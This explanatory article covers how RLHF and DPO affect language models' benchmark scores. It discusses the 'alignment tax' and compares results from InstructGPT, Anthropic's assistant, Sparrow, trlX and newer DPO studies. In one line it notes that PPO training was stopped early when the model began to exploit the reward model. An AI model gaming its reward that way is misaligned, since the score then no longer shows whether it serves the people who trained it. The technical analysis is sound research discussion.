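# Why some RLHF-trained models show no benchmark regression: starting accuracy and differences in human feedback data

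## How RLHF works and what counts as a benchmark regression

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer, or that a model of their judgments scores highly. Developers use it to help turn a program that continues text into one that answers requests, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning usually play no direct part in this training, and scores on them can fall, stay the same or rise afterwards. Explaining these different results requires knowing what each training stage optimises and what is being compared when a model is said to show "no regression".

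### From pretraining to preference pairs

Training starts with pretraining, which produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A base model can hold a lot of knowledge and still be hard to get a direct answer from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, shows Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right answer, George W. Bush, but then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

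In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write example answers and the developer trains the model to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model built from GPT-3 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

Next the developer collects preference data, which consists of prompts with two or more answers each and a record of which answer a labeller judged better. Ouyang's team had labellers rank four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two answers at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better answer, while workers on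 a separate task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one.

These judgments are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were judged by only one labeller to save money.

### Fitting the reward model

Labellers can't judge every answer a model might write during training, so the developer trains a reward model to stand in for them. This is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Developers often build it by replacing the SFT model's last layer, which outputs word probabilities, with one that outputs a score.

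The usual recipe assumes that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other (the Bradley–Terry model). That gives the pairwise loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred ($w$ for "winner"), and $y_l$ is the one the labeller rejected. $\mathcal{D}$ is the preference data, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score from the reward model, with adjustable parameters $\phi$. $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability.

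Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points above the other. Then $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88 and the loss on that pair is about 0.13. If it scores the preferred answer 2 points below the other, the loss is about 2.13. Training adjusts $\phi$ to reduce the average loss.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt would not change the result. Correctness matters only to the extent that the labellers noticed and preferred it.

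### Reinforcement learning, and DPO as a shortcut

In the reinforcement learning stage the model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become likelier. Most early work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the aim in its standard form, which amounts to expected reward minus beta times KL divergence:

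$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{P},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the collection of training prompts, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which this stage began. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi_\theta$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by averaging $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that the model in training writes. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and an answer that training has made twice as likely contributes $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

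The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind the reward model learned from, because the reward model is reliable only near them. According to Rafailov et al., the penalty also preserves variety, since without it the model may produce only a few high-scoring answers.

Neither term of the objective refers to a benchmark, so any change in a benchmark score during this stage is a side effect. Ouyang's team also tried adding a third term, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(x)]$, where $x$ is now ordinary pretraining text and $\gamma$ is a weight. They added it because scores on public tests had fallen without it.

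Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov's team introduced, achieves a similar aim without a reward model. In the known best solution to the objective above, the reward for an answer equals $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. That quantity cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, so the developer can replace $r_\phi$ in the pairwise loss with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and train the language model directly on the preference pairs. DPO is also a form of RLHF in the broad sense of the term.

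Real pipelines differ from this outline in ways that affect what "before RLHF" means. Bai and colleagues had no separate SFT stage on written demonstrations and started from a model trained to behave as though a long prompt of example conversations preceded every input. Developers today also tend to add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking an answer, such as the solution to a maths problem. Lambert says that preference training mostly changes style, with a smaller improvement in capabilities, while this newer stage improves performance where answers can be checked. A finished model's scores reflect all the stages together, so if a developer publishes only the first and last scores, a gain from verifiable rewards could easily hide a loss from preference training.

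### Benchmarks, chance and the number of examples

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The most common score is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. Accuracy means little without the chance level, the score expected from guessing. That level is 25% on a test with four options per question, 50% with two, and close to zero where the model must produce the answer itself, as on the trivia test TriviaQA. A score of 30% is therefore barely above chance on a four-option test but well above it on TriviaQA.

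Accuracy also depends on how the tester presents the question. In zero-shot testing, the model sees only an instruction and the question. In few-shot testing, it first sees some solved examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100. These examples are part of the prompt and don't change the model's weights. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

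The choice between zero-shot and few-shot prompting matters a good deal when comparing a model before and after RLHF. Brown and colleagues point out that zero-shot questions can be unfairly hard, because even a person may not be able to tell what form the answer should take. A base model can lose points for this reason, and SFT or RLHF may then raise its score by teaching it how to respond to an instruction, without adding knowledge. Few-shot examples give the base model some of the same help, which should narrow the gap.

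Smaller formatting details can also affect accuracy. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested models on Lambada, which involves supplying the last word of a passage. They found that formatting choices changed accuracy much more than the alignment method they were studying did.

### A regression needs two named checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at some point in training. A benchmark regression is a fall in score between two named checkpoints, on the same test run in the same way. Take an invented model with these results:

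| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Change from previous checkpoint | Change from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | | |
| After SFT | 55% | −5 points | −5 points |
| After RLHF | 56% | +1 point | −4 points |

Whether this model regressed depends on the baseline. It scored one point higher than the SFT checkpoint, which had 55% accuracy, but four points lower than the base model. The comparison with the SFT checkpoint isolates the effect of RLHF, while the comparison with the base model covers all training after pretraining. A user choosing between the base model and the finished one probably wants the latter. A developer who announces "no regression after RLHF" based on the SFT comparison is correct, but a reader who assumes the baseline is the base model will wrongly conclude that accuracy didn't fall after pretraining.

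### The "alignment tax"

Researchers often call a loss of this kind an "alignment tax", but the phrase originally had a wider meaning. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces it to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the competence that developers might lose by insisting on an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry also defines the term broadly, as whatever developers give up to make an AI aligned rather than unaligned.

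Askell's team brought the word to benchmark scores in 2021, though they weren't testing RLHF. They put a 4,600-word prompt, made up of fourteen fictional conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, in front of the test questions and compared scores with and without it. On two Python coding tests the prompt made small models worse, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada there was a small loss, with no clear dependence on size. Ouyang and colleagues then used "alignment tax" for the lower scores of RLHF models on public datasets, and this is the sense that most papers on the subject now have in mind. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) turns it into a formula:

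$$\Delta_{\mathrm{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{pre}};\,\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{eval}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{safe}};\,\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{eval}})$$

$\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{eval}}$, $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the weights after pretraining, and $\theta_{\mathrm{safe}}$ is the weights after safety training. A positive value means the score fell. The definition uses the base model as the baseline. If all of the invented model's post-training counts as safety training, its tax is four points, even though its RLHF stage raised the score by one point.

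Looking only at benchmarks leaves out other effects of alignment. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, separates three taxes: lost performance, the expense of development, and delay before release. He roughly guesses that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, which no benchmark would measure. Even for lost performance, he prefers to measure the extra computing the aligned model needs at answer time to recover its earlier performance. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

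A report of "no regression" is about the difference between two benchmark scores, which is the same whether or not it is called an alignment tax. The term itself may be wrong. The forum post *pop culture alignment research and taxes* presents a sceptic's argument that if RLHF supplies no safety worth mentioning, calling its effect on benchmarks an alignment tax is a category error.

Published results conflict. Ouyang's team found that RLHF lowered scores on several public datasets, while Bai's team found that it lowered scores for small models and raised them for large ones. The teams used broadly the same method, but they may have compared against different checkpoints, started with models whose accuracy was too low to show a loss, or trained on different kinds of prompts and answers. Their labellers and reward models may also have rated different qualities highly, RLHF may have changed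 their models by different amounts, or some tests may have been too weak to detect the change.

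## The published reports that disagree

The disagreement began with three 2022 papers, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Their models are long out of date, but researchers still cite the papers when discussing how preference training affects benchmark scores.

### OpenAI's InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues ran the same training on three sizes of GPT-3, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). About 40 contractors supplied the human data, including rankings of answers to some 33,000 prompts, mostly from customers of OpenAI's programming interface. The team then trained with PPO and compared the results with GPT-3. These are the few-shot scores on the four tests where they highlighted a regression, with GPT-3 first in each cell and the PPO model second:

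| Test | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 58.9 → 48.1 | 62.3 → 52.3 | 69.8 → 52.0 |
| DROP (F1) | 25.4 → 21.6 | 30.1 → 27.1 | 35.3 → 27.8 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 55.0 → 53.0 | 67.7 → 67.1 | 79.1 → 75.9 |
| French–English translation (BLEU) | 31.4 → 21.7 | 35.5 → 30.0 | 39.9 → 26.6 |

In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage, and F1 measures the word overlap between its answer and a reference answer. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text from four options. BLEU measures the overlap between the model's translation and a reference translation.

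The 175B model lost the most on all four tests. It started more than seven points ahead of the 6B model on SQuADv2 and finished level with it.

Without solved examples in the prompt, the 175B model's scores fell by even more. SQuADv2 went from 64.3 to 43.7, and DROP from 27.5 to 13.1. These results count against the idea that RLHF mainly helps a model that has no examples to follow. Some of the drop could come from the form of the answers, because F1 falls when a correct answer is part of a longer sentence. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the drop is a real loss of reading ability.

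InstructGPT's results were mixed, since other scores went up. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, the 175B model's few-shot score rose from 61.4% to 71.1%, but the 6B model's fell from 68.2% to 58.5%, and the test has only 277 questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the share of the 175B model's answers that were both true and informative rose from 25.1% to 75.2% with the standard question-and-answer prompt.

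The paper's SFT scores can't show which training stage caused the losses, because PPO didn't start from the SFT models in the table. Ouyang's team trained those models for 16 epochs (passes through the data), but started PPO from separate models trained for two epochs on the demonstrations with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The table doesn't include those starting models. The 175B SFT model it does include scored 65.9 on SQuADv2 and 74.1 on HellaSwag few-shot, which would suggest that PPO caused most of the SQuADv2 loss and none of the HellaSwag loss if PPO had started from that model.

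All the PPO scores above come from models trained without the extra pretraining term. The version that OpenAI named InstructGPT included it and recovered most of the losses, which is why the paper's abstract reports "minimal performance regressions on public NLP datasets". Readers could therefore disagree about whether InstructGPT regressed, depending on whether they read only the abstract or only the PPO columns.

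### Anthropic's assistant

Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Most of their results are based on about 140,000 comparisons by crowdworkers, roughly 96,000 from conversations about helpfulness and 44,000 from attempts to provoke harmful answers. They compared each RLHF model with a plain language model of the same size. The tests included HellaSwag, TriviaQA, two sets of school science questions (ARC and OpenBookQA), and MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on many academic subjects.

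The small models suffered what the team called "severe 'alignment taxes'". The 13B and 52B models improved on the zero-shot average and stayed about level in few-shot evaluations, but even these two did not improve on TriviaQA. The team put the dividing line at roughly 10 billion parameters. They published the scores as plots, without a table of exact figures.

A gain that appears only zero-shot suggests that RLHF mostly taught the models how to respond to a question given without examples. A coding experiment in the same paper is consistent with this. Bai's team took models tuned on Python code and gave them the usual RLHF on conversations, which contained hardly any code. The 52B model improved modestly on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. But the code model without RLHF scored slightly higher than the RLHF model when its prompt included a couple of coding examples.

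The change from loss to gain with size may partly reflect other factors, even though Bai's team used one dataset and one method throughout. Almost all the feedback was on answers written by 52B models, so the reward models had seen little that resembled a small model's output. The team also trained the larger models for longer, because those models trained more stably. And they listed the options in each multiple-choice question, which tended to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores.

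### DeepMind's Sparrow

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that can search the web and show its evidence. The team built it on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Raters chose the best of several replies, and in separate conversations they tried to make the model break one of a list of rules, such as not making threats or not offering financial advice. The team trained one reward model on the choices and another on the rule-breaking, then combined the two scores. They used the reinforcement learning algorithm advantage actor-critic (A2C) and trained only the top layers of the network.

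The Sparrow paper tested for an alignment tax on MMLU and TruthfulQA. The questions were rewritten as turns in a conversation, since Sparrow had done most of its training in that format, and web search was switched off because it could turn up the MMLU questions word for word. The paper reports no significant difference between Sparrow and Chinchilla with a dialogue prompt on MMLU's 14,041 questions. On TruthfulQA, both SFT and reinforcement learning improved on the prompted model.

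The baseline, prompted Chinchilla, already had instructions and examples of good conversation in its prompt. If that prompt lowered MMLU accuracy, the comparison would not show the drop. This is less of a concern for TruthfulQA, where every version of Sparrow also beat Chinchilla without the prompt.

### How far the three contradict each other

Glaese and colleagues wrote that their MMLU result contrasted with Ouyang's and agreed with Bai's. But Ouyang's published scores don't include MMLU, and the largest falls Ouyang's team highlighted were in reading comprehension and translation, which neither of the other teams used to check for regressions. All three teams ran some version of TruthfulQA, and their large models improved on it.

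The results do conflict on HellaSwag. OpenAI's 175B model fell by about three points, while Anthropic's two largest models scored above their base models. This disagreement is much narrower than one over whether RLHF lowers benchmark scores in general.

The 2022 results show that being large does not protect a model from regression. OpenAI's 175B model was the largest, and it regressed more than its smaller versions.

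### The disagreement in newer models

Newer studies tend to use DPO, and a language model or a trained reward model often takes the place of the human judge. The results still differ. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, proposed a variant of DPO that gives less weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly, and tested ordinary DPO alongside it. One of their starting points was Mistral-7B after SFT. The preference data were UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with answers from several language models, judged by GPT-4. After ordinary DPO the scores moved in both directions:

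- GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, fell from 38.8% to 31.8%.
- MMLU fell from 59.7% to 57.4%, and WinoGrande, a test of common sense, from 77.9% to 76.7%.
- TruthfulQA rose from 43.0% to 53.1%, ARC from 54.9% to 58.3% and HellaSwag from 62.1% to 64.4%.

The average of the six scores rose from 59.9 to 60.9, according to the paper. (The plain mean of the listed scores is lower, rising from 56.1 to 57.0, but the gain is about the same.) A developer who published only the average would report an improvement, even though the model had lost almost a fifth of its maths score.

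Liu and colleagues acknowledged that knowledge and maths scores fell, and called this an alignment tax. They also argued that general benchmarks are somewhat irrelevant, since alignment aims to make answers fit what people want. That is a fair defence of the method, but the drop still matters to anyone who needs the model for maths.

Their other starting point was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. Ordinary DPO hardly changed the knowledge and maths scores that had fallen for Mistral. MMLU went from 65.7% to 66.1% and GSM8K from 75.7% to 75.4%. WinoGrande fell by 1.2 points, as much as it had for Mistral.

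*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examines how to choose the two answers in a DPO pair when a model has written hundreds for each prompt. It reports no drops on ARC, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA or GSM8K for its trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This roughly agrees with Liu's results for Llama, although the two papers appear at first to contradict each other. The set-up closely resembles Liu's second run, since both studies trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, scored by the reward model ArmoRM. Liu's DPO model improved on three of the four tests and fell by 0.3 points on GSM8K. The substantial drops under DPO occurred in Mistral.

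Two papers with almost the same result can also end up on opposite sides of a literature review because they word their conclusions differently. *SPA* (2025), which introduces a training method that puts harmlessness first, reports MMLU changes of around 2% in either direction for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. It treats these changes as minimal and concludes that alignment did not reduce general capability. Liu's team called a 2.3-point drop on the same test a decline.

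Some reports of "no regression" don't concern accuracy. Xiao and colleagues also tried 21 ways of choosing pairs and found that none took a model below its SFT checkpoint on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges which of two answers is better. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much such scores can change. It compares Llama-3-8B after SFT on a set of chat conversations with a version that also went through DPO on UltraFeedback. With DPO, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 3.7% to 9.4%, and the score on MT-Bench, which also uses a language model as the judge, rose from 4.82 to 5.94 out of 10. It isn't surprising that DPO, which trains a model on preferences, improves results on preference tests, but neither gain shows whether the model kept its ability in maths or its knowledge of facts.

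### Why comparing the studies can't isolate a cause

The table below shows the study designs. "Start" is the model that went into preference training. Where the comparison model was different, the table lists it too.

| Report | Start | Size | Feedback data | Algorithm | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3 after SFT (compared with GPT-3) | 1.3B, 6B, 175B | Contractors' rankings, mostly on customers' prompts | PPO | SQuADv2, DROP, HellaSwag, translation and others | Falls on these four, some rises elsewhere |
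| Bai and colleagues | Model trained to act as if prompted (compared with plain model) | 13M to 52B | Crowdworkers' choices in helpful and adversarial chats | PPO | MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC, TriviaQA and others | Small models fell; 13B and 52B rose zero-shot, level few-shot |
| Glaese and colleagues | Chinchilla after SFT (compared with prompted Chinchilla) | 70B | Raters' choices and judgments of rule-breaking | A2C | MMLU, TruthfulQA | Negligible change on MMLU, no loss on TruthfulQA |
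| Liu and colleagues, first run | Mistral-7B after SFT | 7B | Several models' answers, judged by GPT-4 | DPO | MMLU, GSM8K and four others | MMLU, GSM8K and WinoGrande fell, average rose |
| Liu and colleagues, second run | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8B | Its own answers, scored by ArmoRM | DPO | Same six | MMLU and GSM8K almost level, WinoGrande fell, average rose |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8B | Its own answers, scored by ArmoRM | DPO | ARC, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, GSM8K | No drops |
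| Pang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B after SFT | 8B | Several models' answers, rated by a language model | DPO | AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench | Both rose |

In the first two rows, Ouyang's and Bai's teams both used PPO, but they differed in starting model, size and feedback data, and their tests barely overlapped. Any of these differences could explain why one team saw losses in its largest model and the other didn't, and two results are too few to choose between them. The Sparrow row doesn't help much, because it adds a new algorithm, a new kind of feedback and a third baseline.

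Liu's two runs seem easier to compare, since the same team used the same algorithm and the same six tests, but they can't show whether feedback data or starting accuracy explains the different results. GSM8K fell by 7.0 points for Mistral and 0.3 for Llama. The feedback data could explain this, because Llama learned from its own answers while Mistral learned from answers by other models. So could starting accuracy, since Mistral began at 38.8% and Llama at 75.7%, though the usual worry is that a low starting score hides a loss, and here the model with the lower score lost more. The two models also came from different companies and had different training beforehand.

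Comparisons that vary fewer factors are more informative. Liu's team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data with ordinary DPO and with their own variant. GSM8K accuracy started at 75.7% and ended at 75.4% with DPO and 72.6% with the variant. The difference of almost three points must therefore come from the loss function, the learning rate (which the team tuned separately for each method) or chance.

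Pang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the data. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two answers' ratings, then ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Pairs with a wide gap gave the best AlpacaEval 2 results and pairs with a narrow gap the worst. Only the choice of pairs was meant to differ between runs, so repeating the experiment with GSM8K or MMLU as the outcome would give good evidence on whether feedback data cause regressions.

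### Reasons the teams gave for their own results

A few teams have tried to explain why their scores held up. *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes training Llama-2-7B-chat with a narrower reward, for relying properly on retrieved text rather than for general human preference. The model improved on ARC, MMLU and TruthfulQA, which the researchers hadn't expected. They suggest that the training made it focus more on the information in its prompt, which helps on such tests. Its GSM8K score fell noticeably, perhaps because mathematical reasoning leaves so little room for error. If they are right, the behaviour a reward favours can raise some scores without preventing others from falling.

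Bai's team offered two possible reasons why their large models did well and their small ones didn't. One is that people judged answers from 52B models, so the feedback data may have suited the 52B model better than the rest. This is close to saying that different feedback would have produced a different pattern, but the team raised it as a caveat and didn't test it by collecting feedback on small models' answers.

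The other reason is that large models forget less of what they already know when they learn something new. Earlier research on fine-tuning supports this, and it would explain Anthropic's results. But it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's 175B model was more than three times the size of Anthropic's largest and still lost 18 points on SQuADv2.

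## Choose the checkpoint to compare with

When a developer reports "no regression", the first thing to check is whether the "before" score came from the base model or the SFT model. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest demonstration of how much this matters. The paper mainly introduces an open-source library for RLHF, but the team also scored their models after each training stage and ran PPO on some models that had skipped SFT.

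### The trlX experiment

The team used four open models: three from the Pythia family, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The human feedback was the helpfulness data that Anthropic had released from its assistant project. Each base model had up to four trained versions:

- **SFT:** one pass over the replies that crowdworkers had preferred.
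- **SFT, then PPO:** reinforcement learning from the SFT checkpoint. The reward model picked the preferred reply in 72% of test pairs.
- **PPO alone:** the same reinforcement learning, starting from the base model. This worked only for the two largest models, because the smaller ones couldn't raise their reward without SFT first.
- **ILQL (implicit language Q-learning):** an offline method, which learns from a fixed set of replies instead of replies the model writes during training. Preferred replies earned a reward of +1 and rejected ones −1.

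All the tests were zero-shot. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for the two largest models:

| Model and version | HellaSwag | Lambada | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | OpenBookQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B base | 48.8 | 56.4 | 66.7 | 31.9 | 25.2 | 15.1 |
| 6.9B SFT | 43.2 | 39.8 | 60.6 | 30.9 | 23.6 | 2.7 |
| 6.9B SFT, then PPO | 42.1 | 40.9 | 61.9 | 29.1 | 25.0 | 3.0 |
| 6.9B PPO alone | 49.5 | 60.5 | 67.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 | 14.9 |
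| 6.9B ILQL | 46.9 | 55.7 | 65.4 | 30.1 | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| 20B base | 53.5 | 72.0 | 72.3 | 38.0 | 29.0 | 25.9 |
| 20B SFT | 46.2 | 50.5 | 66.4 | 34.3 | 25.2 | 4.1 |
| 20B SFT, then PPO | 46.3 | 52.9 | 66.6 | 34.7 | 25.6 | 3.7 |
| 20B PPO alone | 54.8 | 61.8 | 73.1 | 38.3 | 30.0 | 22.7 |
| 20B ILQL | 54.1 | 70.9 | 72.0 | 37.5 | 29.4 | 25.1 |

The 6.9B base model answered 15.1% of TriviaQA questions correctly. SFT cut that to 2.7%, and PPO then raised it to 3.0%. A developer who compares only the SFT and PPO scores can truthfully report that RLHF did not lower the score, but the final score is four-fifths lower than the base model's. The version that skipped SFT scored 14.9%, almost the same as the base model.

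The average over the six tests behaves the same way. It falls from 40.7% to 33.5% with SFT and stands at 33.7% after PPO, while PPO alone leaves it about a point above the base model. (The 160M model hardly changed on most tests, but several of its scores were very low to begin with.)

Some of the SFT loss may come from the format of the answers. At 6.9B, the biggest falls were on Lambada and TriviaQA, where the model has to supply the words. Scores on the four multiple-choice tests fell by about six points or less. A model that has learned to write chatty replies might begin with a full sentence where the test expects only a name, and a zero-shot prompt has no examples to show it the expected format. Few-shot scores would have helped distinguish lost knowledge from a change in style.

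### Does the tax come from SFT?

Havrilla and colleagues concluded that the alignment tax is primarily due to SFT. They had good grounds for this, since most of the loss disappeared when they removed the SFT stage. But they tested PPO alone on only two models, and the larger one had mixed results. At 20B, PPO alone cut Lambada from 72.0% to 61.8% and TriviaQA from 25.9% to 22.7%, while the other four scores rose by between 0.3 and 1.3 points. In the appendix, they call the effect of pure RL on benchmark scores negligible. That is hard to reconcile with a ten-point fall on Lambada, even though SFT did far more damage to the same model.

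A bigger problem is that the two stages differed in more than their objective. The team used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of $5\times10^{-5}$ for SFT and between $1\times10^{-6}$ and $8\times10^{-6}$ for PPO, which is at least six times lower. During PPO they also trained only eight of the network's layers, added a KL penalty and stopped early when the model began to exploit the reward model. SFT may have done more harm because it made larger changes to more of the network. Testing this would take an SFT run with PPO's learning rate and the same eight trainable layers.

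The team noticed that the losses grew when they ran SFT on entire dialogues instead of only the assistant's replies.

It's also unclear how much PPO alone improved the model. It raised the reward, but the published human comparisons don't include it. In those comparisons, labellers chose between the SFT model and a prompted, SFT-then-PPO or ILQL model of the same size. PPO alone may have lost little on the benchmarks because it barely changed the model.

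Labellers preferred ILQL to SFT at least 60% of the time at every size, and at 6.9B and 20B ILQL stayed within two points of the base model on every test. So a model can apparently learn from a fixed set of human-preferred replies without much benchmark loss. However, ILQL steers the model partly through extra output layers, which a standard benchmark run may bypass.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found at each stage

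The trlX paper uses its result to reconcile the two best-known reports. According to the paper, OpenAI saw an alignment tax "particularly after supervised fine-tuning", while Anthropic used no supervised fine-tuning (SFT) warm-up and saw small gains in large models. Both descriptions need correcting.

Anthropic skipped SFT on written demonstrations. Bai and colleagues say that their fine-tuning "occurs purely through RL", apart from context distillation, which they consider much closer to prompting. But context distillation was supervised training that taught the models to act as if they had been prompted with example conversations. The team put these conversations before ordinary pretraining text and Stack Exchange questions with top-rated answers, then recorded a 52B model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. They trained models of every size to reproduce those probabilities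 without the conversations, using 350 million tokens in total.

For Anthropic's 52B model, context distillation meant copying its own prompted behaviour, which probably changed it little. The smaller models were trained to copy a much larger one, and they were the ones with severe alignment taxes. Those losses must have come from context distillation or RL, and neither is the kind of SFT that the trlX paper gives as the cause. Anthropic compared the plain models with the RLHF models, so its results don't show how much of the loss came from each step.

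OpenAI published scores for each type of model. These are the zero-shot results of Ouyang and colleagues for the 175B models, with PPO trained without the extra pretraining term:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| French–English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 |
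| QuAC (F1) | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 |

The trlX description fits DROP and HellaSwag, where the SFT model had already lost most of what the PPO model lost, but it doesn't fit the other benchmarks. On SQuADv2, the SFT model was 6.6 points below GPT-3 and the PPO model was 20.6 points below. On QuAC, which asks a series of questions about a passage, the SFT model beat GPT-3 and the PPO model scored well below it. The comparison also depends on model size. At 1.3B, the SFT model scored lower than the PPO model on SQuADv2 (36.9 against 45.4), and GPT-3 scored 52.0.

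PPO didn't start from the models in the SFT column, so these gaps don't isolate its effect. They probably understate PPO's share of the 175B losses, because PPO started from a model with much lighter SFT, which should have caused smaller losses.

The learning rates may help explain why OpenAI's largest model and the trlX models behaved so differently. For the 175B model, Ouyang's team used a peak rate of $2.45\times10^{-6}$ in the SFT run before PPO, and tried $2.55\times10^{-6}$ and $3.74\times10^{-6}$ for PPO. So PPO's rate was about the same as SFT's or higher, whereas in trlX it was about a tenth of SFT's. The two projects also differed in data, model and batch size, so this is only a plausible explanation.

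### Newer comparisons of forgetting

Researchers returned to the question in 2025, mostly under the name "catastrophic forgetting", meaning the loss of old abilities when a model trains on something new. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time, then tested them on others. The training tasks were instruction following, MMLU exam questions, and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. For SFT, they used correct answers written by a 70B Llama model. For RL, they used GRPO, which compares several of the model's own answers to each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers.

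SFT reduced performance on other tasks much more than RL did. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on MMLU questions, SFT raised its MMLU accuracy by 11.1 points but cut its average on the other tasks by 38.5. RL raised MMLU accuracy by 14.6 points and left that average unchanged. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct lost 14.6 points on the other tasks with SFT and 0.2 with RL. Among the 7B and 8B models, the largest loss from RL with GRPO was 3.4 points, when Llama was trained on instruction following. SFT on the same task caused a 27.8-point loss, although it also improved instruction following more than RL did.

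Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers the model being trained has just written. RL makes some of the model's existing answers more likely and others less likely. SFT on another model's answers has to raise the probability of text the model would rarely write, which can take probability away from behaviour that already worked well.

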